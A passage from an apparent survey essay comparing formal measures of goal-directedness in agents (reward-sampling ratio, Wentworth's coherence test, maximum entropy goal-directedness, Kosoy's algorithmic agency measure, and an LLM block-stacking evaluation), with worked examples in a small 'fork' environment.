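The middle step is useful when sparse-reward policies are so easy to tell from random ones that the classifier's outputs cluster near 0 and 1, where the ratio is hard to estimate.

To sample near-optimal policies, Xu and Rivera first draw a margin ε and then a policy within ε of optimal. In larger environments, they train a policy on each reward and accept it however well it performs. This is practical, but policies from the same training process may share quirks unrelated to goals, and a classifier can learn to detect those quirks instead of goal-directedness.

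### Small random environments

The first experiment used 10,000 randomly generated MDPs, each with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Actions were deterministic, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that left the agent where it was. Xu and Rivera solved half of the MDPs for sparse rewards and assigned random policies to the other half. The classifier then had to distinguish the two kinds of policy without access to the rewards.

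Self-loops were the most useful clue, then the number of exits from the states a policy visits, then how long the policy takes to settle into a repeating cycle. Combining the clues raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression. Policies that took more self-loops were more likely to be random, while those that visited states with more exits were more likely to have come from a reward. Xu and Rivera have only weak confidence in the direction of these effects.

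The self-loop result is easy to understand. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, while an optimal policy has a reason to stay only where staying gives more reward than anything it could reach. The result for exits is more interesting, because it fits the idea that policies which serve some reward tend to keep options open. POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of a state's power, rests on the same idea. But Xu and Rivera took these features from Turner and colleagues' theory and gave them to the classifier, and the labels recorded only how each policy was made. The experiment supports the claim that optimal policies in such environments keep their options open, but it can't show that doing so is what we ordinarily mean by having a goal.

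The measure also works only in environments with the right structure. Xu and Rivera solved MDPs with randomly drawn transition probabilities for 10,000 random rewards and found that even the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times. Making the rewards sparser did not help. Deterministic MDPs with randomly chosen transitions gave a similar, slightly weaker result. If nearly all optimal policies are equally common, the ratio is close to 1 for all of them and cannot be used to measure goal-directedness.

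This test was fairly coarse, however. If these environments also had about a million policies, 10,000 uniform draws would produce about 48 pairs of repeats and occasionally a triple, which is what Xu and Rivera saw. But a policy with a ratio of 50 would turn up, on average, only once in about two such experiments. The result therefore rules out policies with ratios in the high hundreds or above, but not smaller differences that an observer would still care about.

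### Trained policies

The second experiment used Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states and 6 actions, in which a taxi on a small grid has to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. An early version, from April 2024, trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, which fell only on end states, and 50 on rewards that fell everywhere. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart and then rated agents trained on the game's usual rewards. At first, the ratings put these agents closer to the sparse-reward policies, as hoped. But the ratings began to fall for agents that had trained for more than about 10,000 episodes, or complete runs of the game, even though more practice would not be expected to make an agent less goal-directed.

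Xu and Rivera reran the experiment with 50 policies trained on rewards for 1% of the states and 50 trained on rewards for all of them, with 10,000 episodes each. Both the decline and the earlier result disappeared. The classifiers put ordinary taxi agents firmly with the dense-reward policies, however long the agents had trained. When the sparse rewards covered 10% of the states, the ratings moved well back towards the sparse side. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a taxi can collect its main reward, for dropping off the passenger, only once, while a policy trained on a random sparse reward can collect it repeatedly by going in circles. If they are right, the rating reflects the shape of the reward as much as the presence of a goal.

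They also damaged each ordinary taxi policy by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have made the policies look less goal-directed, but the ratings hardly changed. They then changed every action in the damaged policies, swapping north with south and east with west but keeping the taxi still wherever it had been still before. The ratings still didn't change. A taxi that drives in the wrong direction everywhere cannot be pursuing the same goal as before, and probably isn't pursuing any. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were measuring something like how often a policy stays put.

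These results count against the classifiers but not necessarily against the ratio. The true ratio could well have dropped when the researchers scrambled the policies, but nobody can compute it in an environment with 6⁵⁰⁰ policies, which is the practical difficulty with the whole approach. Xu and Rivera call the results inconclusive and say that it is hard to find clear cases for testing a measure of goal-directedness.

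Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies of it on maths problems, correcting either every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, ten random tokens, or just one. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity for one set of problems could rank models trained on another set by how many tokens had been corrected. Correcting few or many tokens resembles giving sparse or dense rewards, but correcting one random token does not give a model a distant outcome to aim for. The experiment shows that the type of training affects a model's internal activity in a way that can be detected on new data, though Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up quirks of the fine-tuning process.

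### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth objected that such a measure should consider only distant goals. If rewards can be given at every step, every behaviour fits some reward, as Shah's argument showed. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth (2024) asks whether a policy could be the best way to bring about some outcome at the end, with no rewards along the way.

He illustrates this with a game in which a player starts with a number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Only the final number earns points. From 23, the available operations lead to 23, 25, 22 or 70. Whatever each final number is worth, the value of holding 23 now must equal the highest value among those four numbers on the next turn. In general,

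V_t(s) = max V_{t+1}(s′),

where s′ ranges over the states that the agent can reach from s in one step. The final scores appear only on the last turn. An observer can therefore check whether a policy is consistent with some such values without knowing what the goal is, and without drawing up a list of goals.

Wentworth's simplest example of a policy that fails the test goes from A to B when it could have stayed at A, and from B to A when it could have stayed at B. The first choice implies that B is worth more, and the second that A is. Both choices can be optimal only if the agent values A and B equally. Any policy is optimal if every outcome has the same value, so the test has to exclude that case.

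*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a general version of this for deterministic environments. If an optimal policy sometimes ends in one final state and sometimes in another when it could have reached either, the two states must have equal value. The policies that are optimal only for an agent indifferent to everything are exactly those for which such equalities link all the final states. One example is a policy that always stays where it is in a world where it could go anywhere.

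The two-place environment shows how much this objection matters for the reward-sampling ratio. When rewards were attached to places, always moving and always staying both had a ratio of 0, and both fail Wentworth's test. But Xu and Rivera's basic definition attaches rewards to moves. Always moving is then optimal whenever, at each place, the reward for staying is no more than a weighted average of the rewards for the two moves. With uniformly drawn rewards and γ = 0.9, this happens in 29% of draws. Always moving now has a ratio of about 1.17, so it counts as slightly more goal-directed than a typical random policy. An agent that values moving for its own sake might well act this way, but this behaviour is a poor example of working towards a distant goal.

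So Wentworth is right about the version with rewards on every move. The objection is weaker against the general idea of averaging over goals, because we can instead attach rewards to end states and average over those.

One of the researchers who had proposed the ratio replied by suggesting that we mark off a region of the environment that contains no rewards and look at how the policy leaves it. We would check whether the policy takes the shortest path to whichever exit it uses, and whether, for any two exits, it always prefers one unless the other is closer by some fixed number of steps. We would also check whether these preferences put all the exits in a consistent order. The researcher added that a policy can leave by many different exits without being incoherent, since several exits may be almost equally good. Similarly, someone who likes two bakeries about equally will go to whichever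 is nearer.

This shopper passes Wentworth's strict test only if the two bakeries are assigned exactly equal value. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* notes that the argument extends to approximately optimal agents, for which the values need only be within some margin of each other. That is a sensible repair, but it reintroduces the question of how wide the margin should be. If it is as wide as the gap between the best and worst outcomes, the test no longer rules anything out.

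Goals also arguably shouldn't be restricted to distant outcomes. A reader of Wentworth's post gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour the whole time. Bob is clearly goal-directed, but a test based only on his final bank balance could count honest choices that cost him money as mistakes.

Xu and Rivera tried to check Wentworth's equation on Taxi by measuring how far a learning agent's estimates departed from it. The departure grew as the agent trained, which they took as a sign that the equation's assumption of no reward along the way is too strong. I don't think we can learn much about the test from this. Taxi deducts a point for most steps, so an agent that learns the game correctly has to violate an equation that leaves out those deductions, while a table of all-zero estimates satisfies it perfectly.

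A more serious problem is that in some environments every policy passes the test. Another reader of the post pointed out that this happens whenever there is only one path to each state. Two choices can then never conflict, because the agent never faces the same pair of outcomes from two different places. The fork's rooms are like this, so the test cannot distinguish an agent that turns right from one that turns left. The same is true of a language model if we treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. A model that picked each token from a fixed table of random choices would pass, and so would one trying to persuade its reader of something.

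## The view that goal-directedness is measured against the best-fitting goal

The reward-sampling ratio and the comparison of agents with devices both average over many possible goals, so someone has to decide how much weight each goal gets. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), introduced by MacDermott and colleagues, needs no weights. It measures how well one goal predicts a system's decisions. If the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score among a class of candidate goals. Goals that fit badly therefore don't lower the score, and a second goal that fits as well as the first doesn't raise it.

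### From a goal to a score

To test whether a mouse wants cheese, an observer first has to turn that idea into a prediction that a single mistake would not refute. MacDermott and colleagues use a range of models, one for each average utility that a policy could earn. Each model is the most random policy that earns that average, with randomness measured by entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Choosing the most random policy means assuming nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how good it is at reaching it.

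Suppose that getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on, earns 0.6 on average. A mouse that finds it 90% of the time on the left and 70% of the time on the right also earns 0.6, but its policy is less random, and wanting cheese doesn't explain the difference between the two sides. The model for 0.6 therefore heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side. This is a Boltzmann-rational policy, the kind Skalse and colleagues studied, with β = ln 2.

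The score compares the best of these models with random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over models m of E_π[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/k) ) ].

Here U is the utility function, π is the system's actual policy, d is its decision in situation s, and k is the number of options the system had. The sum covers all the decisions in a run, and E_π averages over the runs that π produces. For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, the model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss gets ln ½, or −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that is always right scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

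MacDermott and colleagues read the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. The perfect mouse's score adds up to 6.9 over ten trials, which means its choices are 1,024 times as likely under the cheese hypothesis as under chance. For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, the typical factor after ten trials is only about 7.

With several decisions in a row, the value of a move depends on what the agent will do later, and the models assume that it will go on making mistakes. They replace the usual value of a state with a "soft" one:

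Q(s, a) = reward now + average V of the next state,

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a)).

The model then takes action a with probability exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). With β = 0 it acts at random, and with a negative β it favours actions with low value. The search for the best β compares the model's average reward with the agent's. It raises β if the agent's is higher and lowers β if the agent's is lower, until the two are equal. This requires running the model in the environment with each candidate β, so recordings of the agent's behaviour are not enough.

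Fitting β also solves a problem with older methods, which put the utility straight into the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1. Under those methods, doubling the utilities for a mouse that always finds the cheese raises the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse appears more goal-directed even though only the units have changed. With MEG, β halves when the utilities double, so the prediction stays the same.

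MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. Rescaling the utility or adding a constant doesn't change it. The score is at least zero, which a random policy gets, and at most the sum of ln k over all the decisions, which a policy gets if it is the only optimal one for the goal. A system scores zero for any goal that its decisions can't affect.

When the goal is given, MEG depends on the policy only through the average reward it earns. This follows from the form of the models, in which the log of each predicted probability is β(Q − V). When these logs are added up over a run, each state's V cancels on average against the V inside the previous Q, which leaves β times the total reward, minus βV for the starting state. In the fork, the highest possible score is ln 2 + ln 3 = 1.79.

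| Policy | Average reward | MEG for the fork's usual rewards | MEG for the best-fitting end-state reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then A | 1 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Right, then B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.79 |
| Right, then C | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 1.79 |
| Left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

An agent that always ends up in C is perfectly predictable, yet it scores almost nothing for the usual rewards. It earns 0.4, and a random agent would earn 0.39, so its result is no evidence that it is pursuing those rewards. The agent that goes to B is within 0.1 of optimal, but its score is only about half that of the agent that goes to A. A model earning 0.95 would choose B only about 42% of the time, because it would slightly favor A. When the search can also select the reward, all three agents that go right get the maximum score, each with a reward that favors the room it goes to.

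The last row looks odd because turning left is the worst thing an agent can do under the usual rewards. MEG scores a policy that minimises a utility function (with β going to minus infinity) as highly as one that maximises it, since both are unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance. This separates seeking from avoiding when the goal is given, but it makes no difference when the search covers all utilities over some outcome, because avoiding cheese is then also a goal.

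### Why a broad goal earns a lower score

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic worried that the top score depends on there being a single best policy. MacDermott replied that the measure should work this way. Following the only optimal policy for a goal is strong evidence of goal-directedness, while following one of many is weaker evidence because it is more likely to happen by accident. If utility is constant, every policy is optimal, and nobody would want to call them all highly goal-directed.

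We can put numbers on the reply using the fork. Suppose the agent goes right and then to A, and we score this same behavior against four goals. If only A is worth 1 and everywhere else is worth 0, the score is ln 6, or 1.79. If B is also worth 1, the best model picks A only half the time, and the score drops to ln 3, or 1.10. If all three rooms are worth 1, it drops to ln 2, or 0.69, and if the dead end is too, it drops to zero. Each score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random agent would satisfy the goal, which is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 respectively.

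This makes sense if the score measures evidence, but it's a problem for anyone who wants to know the goal, because the search selects the narrowest goal that the behaviour happens to achieve. An agent that would be happy in any room, but goes to A out of habit, scores 0.69 for its actual goal and 1.79 for the goal of reaching A, which it doesn't have.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the general problem of how to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it in under a certain number of minutes. If a player always wins within an hour, and a random player would do that less often than win at all, then winning within an hour gets the higher MEG score, whether or not the player cares about the time.

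MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. The agent receives a reward of 10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square, and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up, towards the cliff.

In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and took an optimal policy for each version. They first measured how goal-directed each policy was with respect to the reward it was built to maximise. Then they trained a small neural network, which assigned a utility to every square, to find the utilities that best predicted the same policy.

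| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal grows, the score for the true reward roughly halves, though it rises a little at the end. More policies do well on a larger goal, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for the best utility found hardly changes, which MacDermott and colleagues explain by where the agents spend their time. Even with four goal squares available, the optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest ones, so a utility that rewards only those predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does.

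So the best-fitting goal can fit the agents' behaviour much better than the true one. We know what these agents were maximising because the researchers chose it, but for the larger goals the search still selected something narrower. The narrower goal better describes what the agents do in this grid, but it is a worse guide to what they would do if someone walled off the nearest goal squares.

The first row of the table shows a different problem. The true reward is itself a utility over squares, so a perfect search over a flexible enough class should have scored at least 37.8, but the network averaged 34.3 over several runs. The search improves the utility in small steps and can get stuck at one that no small change improves. Its result is therefore a lower bound on MEG, and only an approximate one if the researchers also have to estimate the soft values by sampling. A high score is informative,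 but a low one may mean only that the search missed a better-fitting goal, as we know it did with a single goal square.

In the other experiment, the agents followed a good policy but took a random action some fraction of the time. With 10% random actions, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility found. At 30% the two scores were 0.95 and 11.0, and at 50% they were 0.20 and 2.9.

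Both scores should fall as moves become more random, but the gap between them at 10% is striking. For a single choice among four moves, one of which is best, making 10% of moves at random lowers the highest possible score by about a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.04. The score for the best-fitting utility fell by about the same proportion, from around 34 to 26.1. The score for the true reward fell much further, probably because it depends only on the average reward. Each random step near the cliff can lose the agent a lot of reward, and the model with the same low average plays almost at random everywhere, so it poorly describes an agent that does the right thing nine times in ten. Boltzmann-rational agents make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward, whereas these agents made large and small mistakes equally often. The search could avoid this problem by choosing a different utility,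 presumably one that penalizes the same mistakes less.

A score of 2.4 could thus come from an agent that barely pursues the reward or from one that pursues it steadily but makes mistakes the model of error doesn't describe. Real animals and machines make many kinds of mistakes, so a gap between the true reward's score and the best-fitting reward's score may reflect a flaw in the model of error rather than a different goal.

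### When a means looks like an end

The search also has to be over something. An observer might consider utilities over which room the agent enters, over whether it finds cheese there, or over how hungry it is a week later. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that relates the scores for nearer and more distant outcomes. Let D be the decisions, T a distant outcome and S something in between. If D tells us nothing more about T once we know S, then

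MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

Under that condition, the behaviour looks at least as directed at the intermediate step as at the final goal. MacDermott and colleagues call such a step a pseudo-terminal goal.

The proof translates every goal about T into a goal about S. Suppose an agent in the fork wants only cheese, and room A contains cheese nine times in ten, B half the time, C one time in ten and the dead end never. We can give the end states utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 and forget about the cheese. In general, each value s of the intermediate step gets the average utility of what follows it:

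U_S(s) = Σ_t P(T = t | S = s) U_T(t).

The condition guarantees that these probabilities don't depend on the agent's policy. Every policy therefore earns the same on average under U_S as under U_T, and the most random policy at each level of success is also the same. So goals about rooms can produce every model that goals about cheese can. They may produce others as well, so the maximum over goals about rooms is at least as high as the maximum over goals about cheese.

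The condition excludes a good deal. The mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 when the cheese is treated as its goal, but zero when the goal is the intermediate step of being on a particular side. It goes left half the time and right half the time, so assuming it prefers one side doesn't help predict where it goes. The mouse chose its side in response to where the cheese was, and knowing that it is on the left doesn't tell us whether it got the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues explain this by what the agent wants from the intermediate step. A means is indistinguishable from an end if the agent wants the same thing from it regardless of circumstances, but it need not look like a goal if what the agent wants varies with circumstances, as it does for the mouse.

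In the fork, whether the condition holds depends on which decisions the observer counts. The intermediate step here is whether the agent reaches the hub. If the observer counts both decisions, the condition fails because the choice at the hub affects where the agent ends up. An agent that goes to A then scores 0.69 for reaching the hub and 1.79 for its end state, the more distant goal. If the observer counts only the first move and treats the second as part of the environment, the condition holds and both scores are 0.69, so an agent that goes right appears equally directed toward the hub and the rooms beyond it.

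For the saver, the intermediate step is the bank balance. If saving affects the future only through the balance, and nothing else connects the decision to save with what happens later, the saver must look at least as directed at having money as at having a house. This condition fails if the saver puts more aside whenever house prices rise, because prices then influence both the saving and the chance of buying a house. The decision to save still helps predict whether the saver will buy a house, even when the balance is known.

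MacDermott and colleagues see a practical advantage here, since an observer doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead. An agent directed at next week's state must also be directed at tomorrow's, provided that tomorrow's state includes everything through which today's decisions can affect next week. This result is useful for detecting goal-directedness early but nearly useless for identifying the goal, because tomorrow's state may serve many different plans for next week.

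### The observer's choices

MEG leaves the choice of variables to the observer, and MacDermott and colleagues say the score depends heavily on that choice. If the variables include the agent's own actions, and the class of utilities is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the class then includes Shah's reward for doing whatever the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

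The opposite error is to leave out a variable that the system's goal depends on. An observer who tracks which side the mouse ends up on, but not where the cheese is, will find no evidence of a goal. For a system that takes instructions, the variables have to include the instruction, or the system's goal will appear to change at random. The level of detail can also matter, such as whether "cheese" is a yes-or-no variable or a quantity. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score reflects a lack of evidence in the chosen variables and doesn't establish that the system has no goals.

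The same reading resolves some of the puzzles that Rajcic and Søgaard raise about the measure. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard object that without cheese all behaviour becomes equally goal-directed towards it, and that the result for the black hole depends on how one draws the causal diagram. But whatever the diagram, every policy in these mazes gets the same utility, so the only model is the random one and the score is zero. As they point out, zero is also the highest score any mouse could get there. That seems the right result for a maze in which no behaviour could reveal a preference for cheese, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the mouse has no such preference.

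The score also depends on the situations the agent encounters. MEG averages over the runs that the policy actually produces, so what the agent would do elsewhere doesn't count. Take two agents that would both choose A at the hub and differ only at the start, where one turns right and the other turns left. The first scores 1.79 and the second 0.69, because the second never reaches the hub. MacDermott and colleagues note that, for this reason, two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores in larger environments. A goal may also predict behaviour well in one set of situations only because it coincides with the real goal there, as warmth does with cheese under the heat lamp. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from such spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

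### Choosing the best goal after a penalty for complexity

MEG excludes contrived goals by restricting the variables. An alternative is to allow every goal but penalize complicated ones. Vanessa Kosoy does this in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Her measure is called ADAM, for "algorithmic descriptive agency measure".

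It uses K(x), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces x. Take a policy π, and interpret it as trying to maximise a utility U, given some starting beliefs ζ about the world. Then find the simplest policy π′ that does at least as well as π by those lights. The agency of π is

g(π) = max over U and ζ of [ min K(π′) − K(U, ζ) ].

The first term is large if performing that well requires a complicated policy. The second is small if the goal and the beliefs are easy to state. As in MEG, the best interpretation determines the score.

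Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the rules of a game and what counts as winning, and no program shorter than 50,000 bits plays as well as some expert. The expert then has at least 49,000 bits of agency. The expert would also be perfect under Shah's reward for doing whatever the policy does, but stating that reward takes about as many bits as stating the expert's policy, so the difference is about zero. Since π does as well as itself, no computable policy can have many more bits of agency than it takes to describe it. Kosoy reads g(π) as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

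Kosoy's measure and MEG can give very different results. If the fork is lengthened so that the agent has to go right ten times before it picks a room, a random agent would reach A once in 3,072 runs, so an agent that always reaches A has a MEG of 8.03. Its agency on Kosoy's measure is close to zero, because "go right until the hub, then take A" is no longer than "A is good". MEG is high because the agent is unlikely to succeed by accident, but Kosoy's measure detects only success that is hard to produce, and walking down a corridor is easy.

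A reader objected that a very capable agent may not need a long program. A short program could contain the goal and an instruction to search through all possible plans for the best one. The first term is then only slightly larger than the second, so the agent scores close to zero despite being very capable. Kosoy agreed that this is an important point and regards the version above as a toy model. A realistic version would count the time and memory a program uses as well as its length, so that a short program that runs for a very long time no longer counts as simple. This requires choosing how many bits a second of computing is worth, as does Orseau and colleagues' penalty for running time.

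The penalty may not pick out one goal. Kosoy treats every utility function that comes close to the maximum as a candidate, and expects the candidates to agree only when the agency is very high. A rock, at the low extreme, has no single right utility function. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, has infinite agency. It considers every computable environment and is too demanding for any real computer to run. Kosoy conjectured that if the same AIXI policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must agree up to scale and an added constant in the neighbourhood of any possible history.

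The conjecture is false as stated, as Kosoy now acknowledges. If we set the agent's utility function to zero for everything that would follow an action it never takes, the agent still doesn't take that action, so its behaviour is the same. Even with infinite agency, then, more than one utility function can fit an agent's behaviour, just as we couldn't tell whether room C was worth 0.4 or 0.1 to an agent that always chose A. Kosoy thinks that some weaker version of the conjecture may be true.

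A penalty for complexity removes the more bizarre candidate goals, but it can't distinguish between equally simple ones, such as cheese and warmth.

### Testing a goal that the experimenter has stated

With language models, an experimenter can avoid searching for the best-fitting goal by telling the model what to do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a goal it has been given. The paper criticises earlier work, including MEG, which Tom Everitt helped develop, for equating goal-directedness with performance. The criticism is fair when the goal is known, because MEG then depends only on the average reward, which can be the same for a weak agent doing its best and a strong one that isn't trying.

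Their measure divides the ability out:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full capability − random result).

If random towers of blocks average 15 cm, and a model would reach 18 cm using all its skill but reaches only 17 cm, its goal-directedness is two thirds. Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model would achieve at full capability by testing each skill separately, then simulating an agent that applies all of them to the whole task.

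The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so averaging several measurements would give a better estimate. In other tasks, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with interference from random actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

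Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them more than once, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of its full ability.

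The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the tasks. Except for the Gemini models, it was also similar when Everitt and colleagues measured persistence differently, by having a tower collapse and seeing whether the model rebuilt it. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting trait of each model. It rests on the assumption that models try their hardest on the small tests and understand how the small tasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the second part by reading the logs and found that the models nearly always understood this.

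Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, and that training may have given the models other goals, such as keeping answers short or finishing promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be weakly directed towards building the towers, or it may be pursuing brevity very consistently. Its score for building towers would be the same in either case.

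## How a high score can leave the goal unknown

The fork is small enough to score by hand, and the two kinds of measure give conflicting scores for even its simplest behaviours. Xu and Rivera's reward-sampling ratio averages over randomly drawn goals, while best-fit MEG uses whichever single goal predicts the behaviour best. Neither paper scores the fork, so we calculated every figure for it below from their definitions.

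### Three behaviours in the fork

One agent always goes left, another goes right and picks a room at random, and a third goes right and always picks A.

To compute the ratio, we draw a random reward for each of the four end states. The dead end gets the highest reward in a quarter of the draws, so an optimal agent goes left with probability 1/4. A random policy goes left with probability 1/2, so the ratio for going left is 0.5. An optimal agent reaches the hub with probability 3/4 and a random policy with probability 1/2, so the ratio for reaching the hub is 1.5. "Right, then A" has the same ratio, because its probabilities are 1/4 and 1/6. The ratio applies to policies that never choose at random, so we score the agent that picks a room at random only for reaching the hub, which it does reliably.

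| Behaviour | Reward-sampling ratio | Best-fit MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Right, then a random room | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Right, then always A | 1.5 | 1.79 |

The ratio singles out the agent that goes left, and MEG the one that always picks A. Under the ratio, turning left is evidence against having a goal. Only one of the four end states lies to the left, but half of all random policies go there, so turning left halves the odds that the policy came from a reward. MEG doesn't depend on how many goals lie in each direction. Wanting the dead end perfectly predicts the left turn, and wanting any of the rooms perfectly predicts the right turn. Each prediction improves on a coin toss by ln 2, or about 0.69.

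Adding rooms widens the gap. With 99 rooms, the ratio for going left falls to 0.02 and the ratio for going right rises to 1.98, but MEG is still 0.69 for both the agent that goes left and the one that picks a room at random.

The agent that goes left gets a lower ratio, and whether it should depends on which goals we expected. If half of all agents wanted the dead end, agents would go left as often as random policies do, and both directions would have a ratio of 1. Assuming that every end state is equally likely to be the goal is a reasonable default for an observer who knows nothing about which goals are likely, but it makes an agent with an unusual goal look less goal-directed than an equally determined agent with a common one. MEG avoids this, but it ignores any knowledge we have about which goals are likely.

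The two measures also differ on the choice of room. The ratio is the same whether or not the agent commits to A, because an optimal agent that reaches the hub picks A a third of the time, as a random agent does. MEG rises from 0.69 to 1.79 when the agent commits to A, because the hypothesis that it wants A predicts a choice that would otherwise be a one-in-three guess.

### What the random baseline contributes

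Both measures compare the agent with a baseline that chooses each action at random. If the baseline instead chooses its destination at random, with each end state equally likely, it goes left a quarter of the time, as an optimal agent with a random reward does, and all the ratios become 1. With the original baseline, the ratio is therefore higher for the branch with options only because of how often random actions lead to the dead end.

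MEG scores would change as well. With the same baseline, going left into the dead end would score ln 4, or 1.39, the same as going right and always picking A. Going right and picking a room at random would score only 0.29, because the baseline agent already ends up in some room three-quarters of the time.

No experiment can show which baseline is correct, because the baseline defines what counts as acting without a goal. A baseline that chooses actions at random is convenient because it needs no knowledge of where the actions lead, but most real systems without goals, such as a thrown stone, don't behave that way.

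### Ten correct turns

The baseline matters even more when the path to the hub is longer. With N = 10, the agent has to go right ten times in a row. An agent that is optimal for a random reward still does this three times in four, but a random policy does it once in 1,024 tries. The ratio is

(3/4) / (1/1,024) = 768.

If one policy in a thousand came from a reward, seeing the agent reach the hub would raise the probability that its policy came from a reward to about 43%. But the ten turns give only 0.415 bits of information about which end state the agent wants, the same as a single turn.

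The two results fit together exactly. A random policy has one chance in 2¹⁰ of making the ten turns, so for an agent that wants A, the path provides 10 bits of evidence for "wants A" over "acts at random". We can split this into evidence that the agent has some goal and evidence that the goal is A:

log₂ 1,024 = log₂ 768 + log₂ (4/3), or 10 = 9.585 + 0.415.

Nearly all of the evidence supports the agent having a goal, and this share grows with the length of the path. With N = 20, this part is 19.585 and the remainder is 0.415.

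The ratio of 768 also depends on treating each turn as random and independent of the others. The alternative could instead be one of Orseau and colleagues' devices, a very simple one that cannot tell junctions apart and so turns the same way at all of them. If we don't know which way it turns, we give it a probability of 1/2 of reaching the hub, and the ratio falls from 768 to 1.5. Ten right turns are strong evidence against random turning but hardly any against a habit of turning right. If the correct turns varied between junctions, this device would not reach the hub, and the path would again be good evidence of a goal.

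### Scoring one agent towards several goals

Suppose the agent with the long path picks a room at random every time it reaches the hub. An observer who suspects that it wants A can calculate MEG for a utility of 1 in A and 0 elsewhere. The agent reaches A in a third of its runs and a random agent does so in one run in 3,072. When a goal is either reached or missed, as here, with probability p for the agent and q for a random one, the score is

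p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which gives 2.04. The same calculation gives 2.04 for B and 2.04 for C.

| Goal | MEG if the agent picks a room at random | MEG if it always picks A |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 2.04 | 8.03 |
| B only | 2.04 | 0.0003 |
| C only | 2.04 | 0.0003 |
| A or B | 4.26 | 7.34 |
| Any room | 6.93 | 6.93 |

With a score of 2.04 per run, the agent's choices over ten runs are typically more than 700 million times as likely under "wants A" as under random action. The evidence for B and for C is equally strong, and the evidence for "any room" is far stronger. An observer who tested only "wants A" could easily miss this and conclude that the agent wants A. A large score towards one goal shows that the goal predicts the agent's choices better than chance does, but another goal may predict them better still.

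If the agent always picks A, the score towards B drops from 2.04 to 0.0003. The agent never reaches B, but a random agent almost never does either, so its behaviour gives almost no evidence about B. The remaining score comes from avoidance, which MEG counts as much as seeking. In the basic fork, this remainder is large enough to mislead. An agent that always picks A scores 0.18 towards B, while one that picks at random, and so reaches B a third of the time, scores only 0.08. The signed version of the score that MacDermott and colleagues suggest turns the 0.18 into −0.18.

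If the agent that always picks A is only near-optimal, even it may not like A best. Suppose a fork has 99 rooms and a single turn, rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and an agent settles on any end state whose reward is within 0.1 of the highest. When this agent settles on A, A is its favourite only about 10% of the time. The best-fit MEG for always going to A is still 5.29, the maximum for that environment.

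### Is keeping options open a goal?

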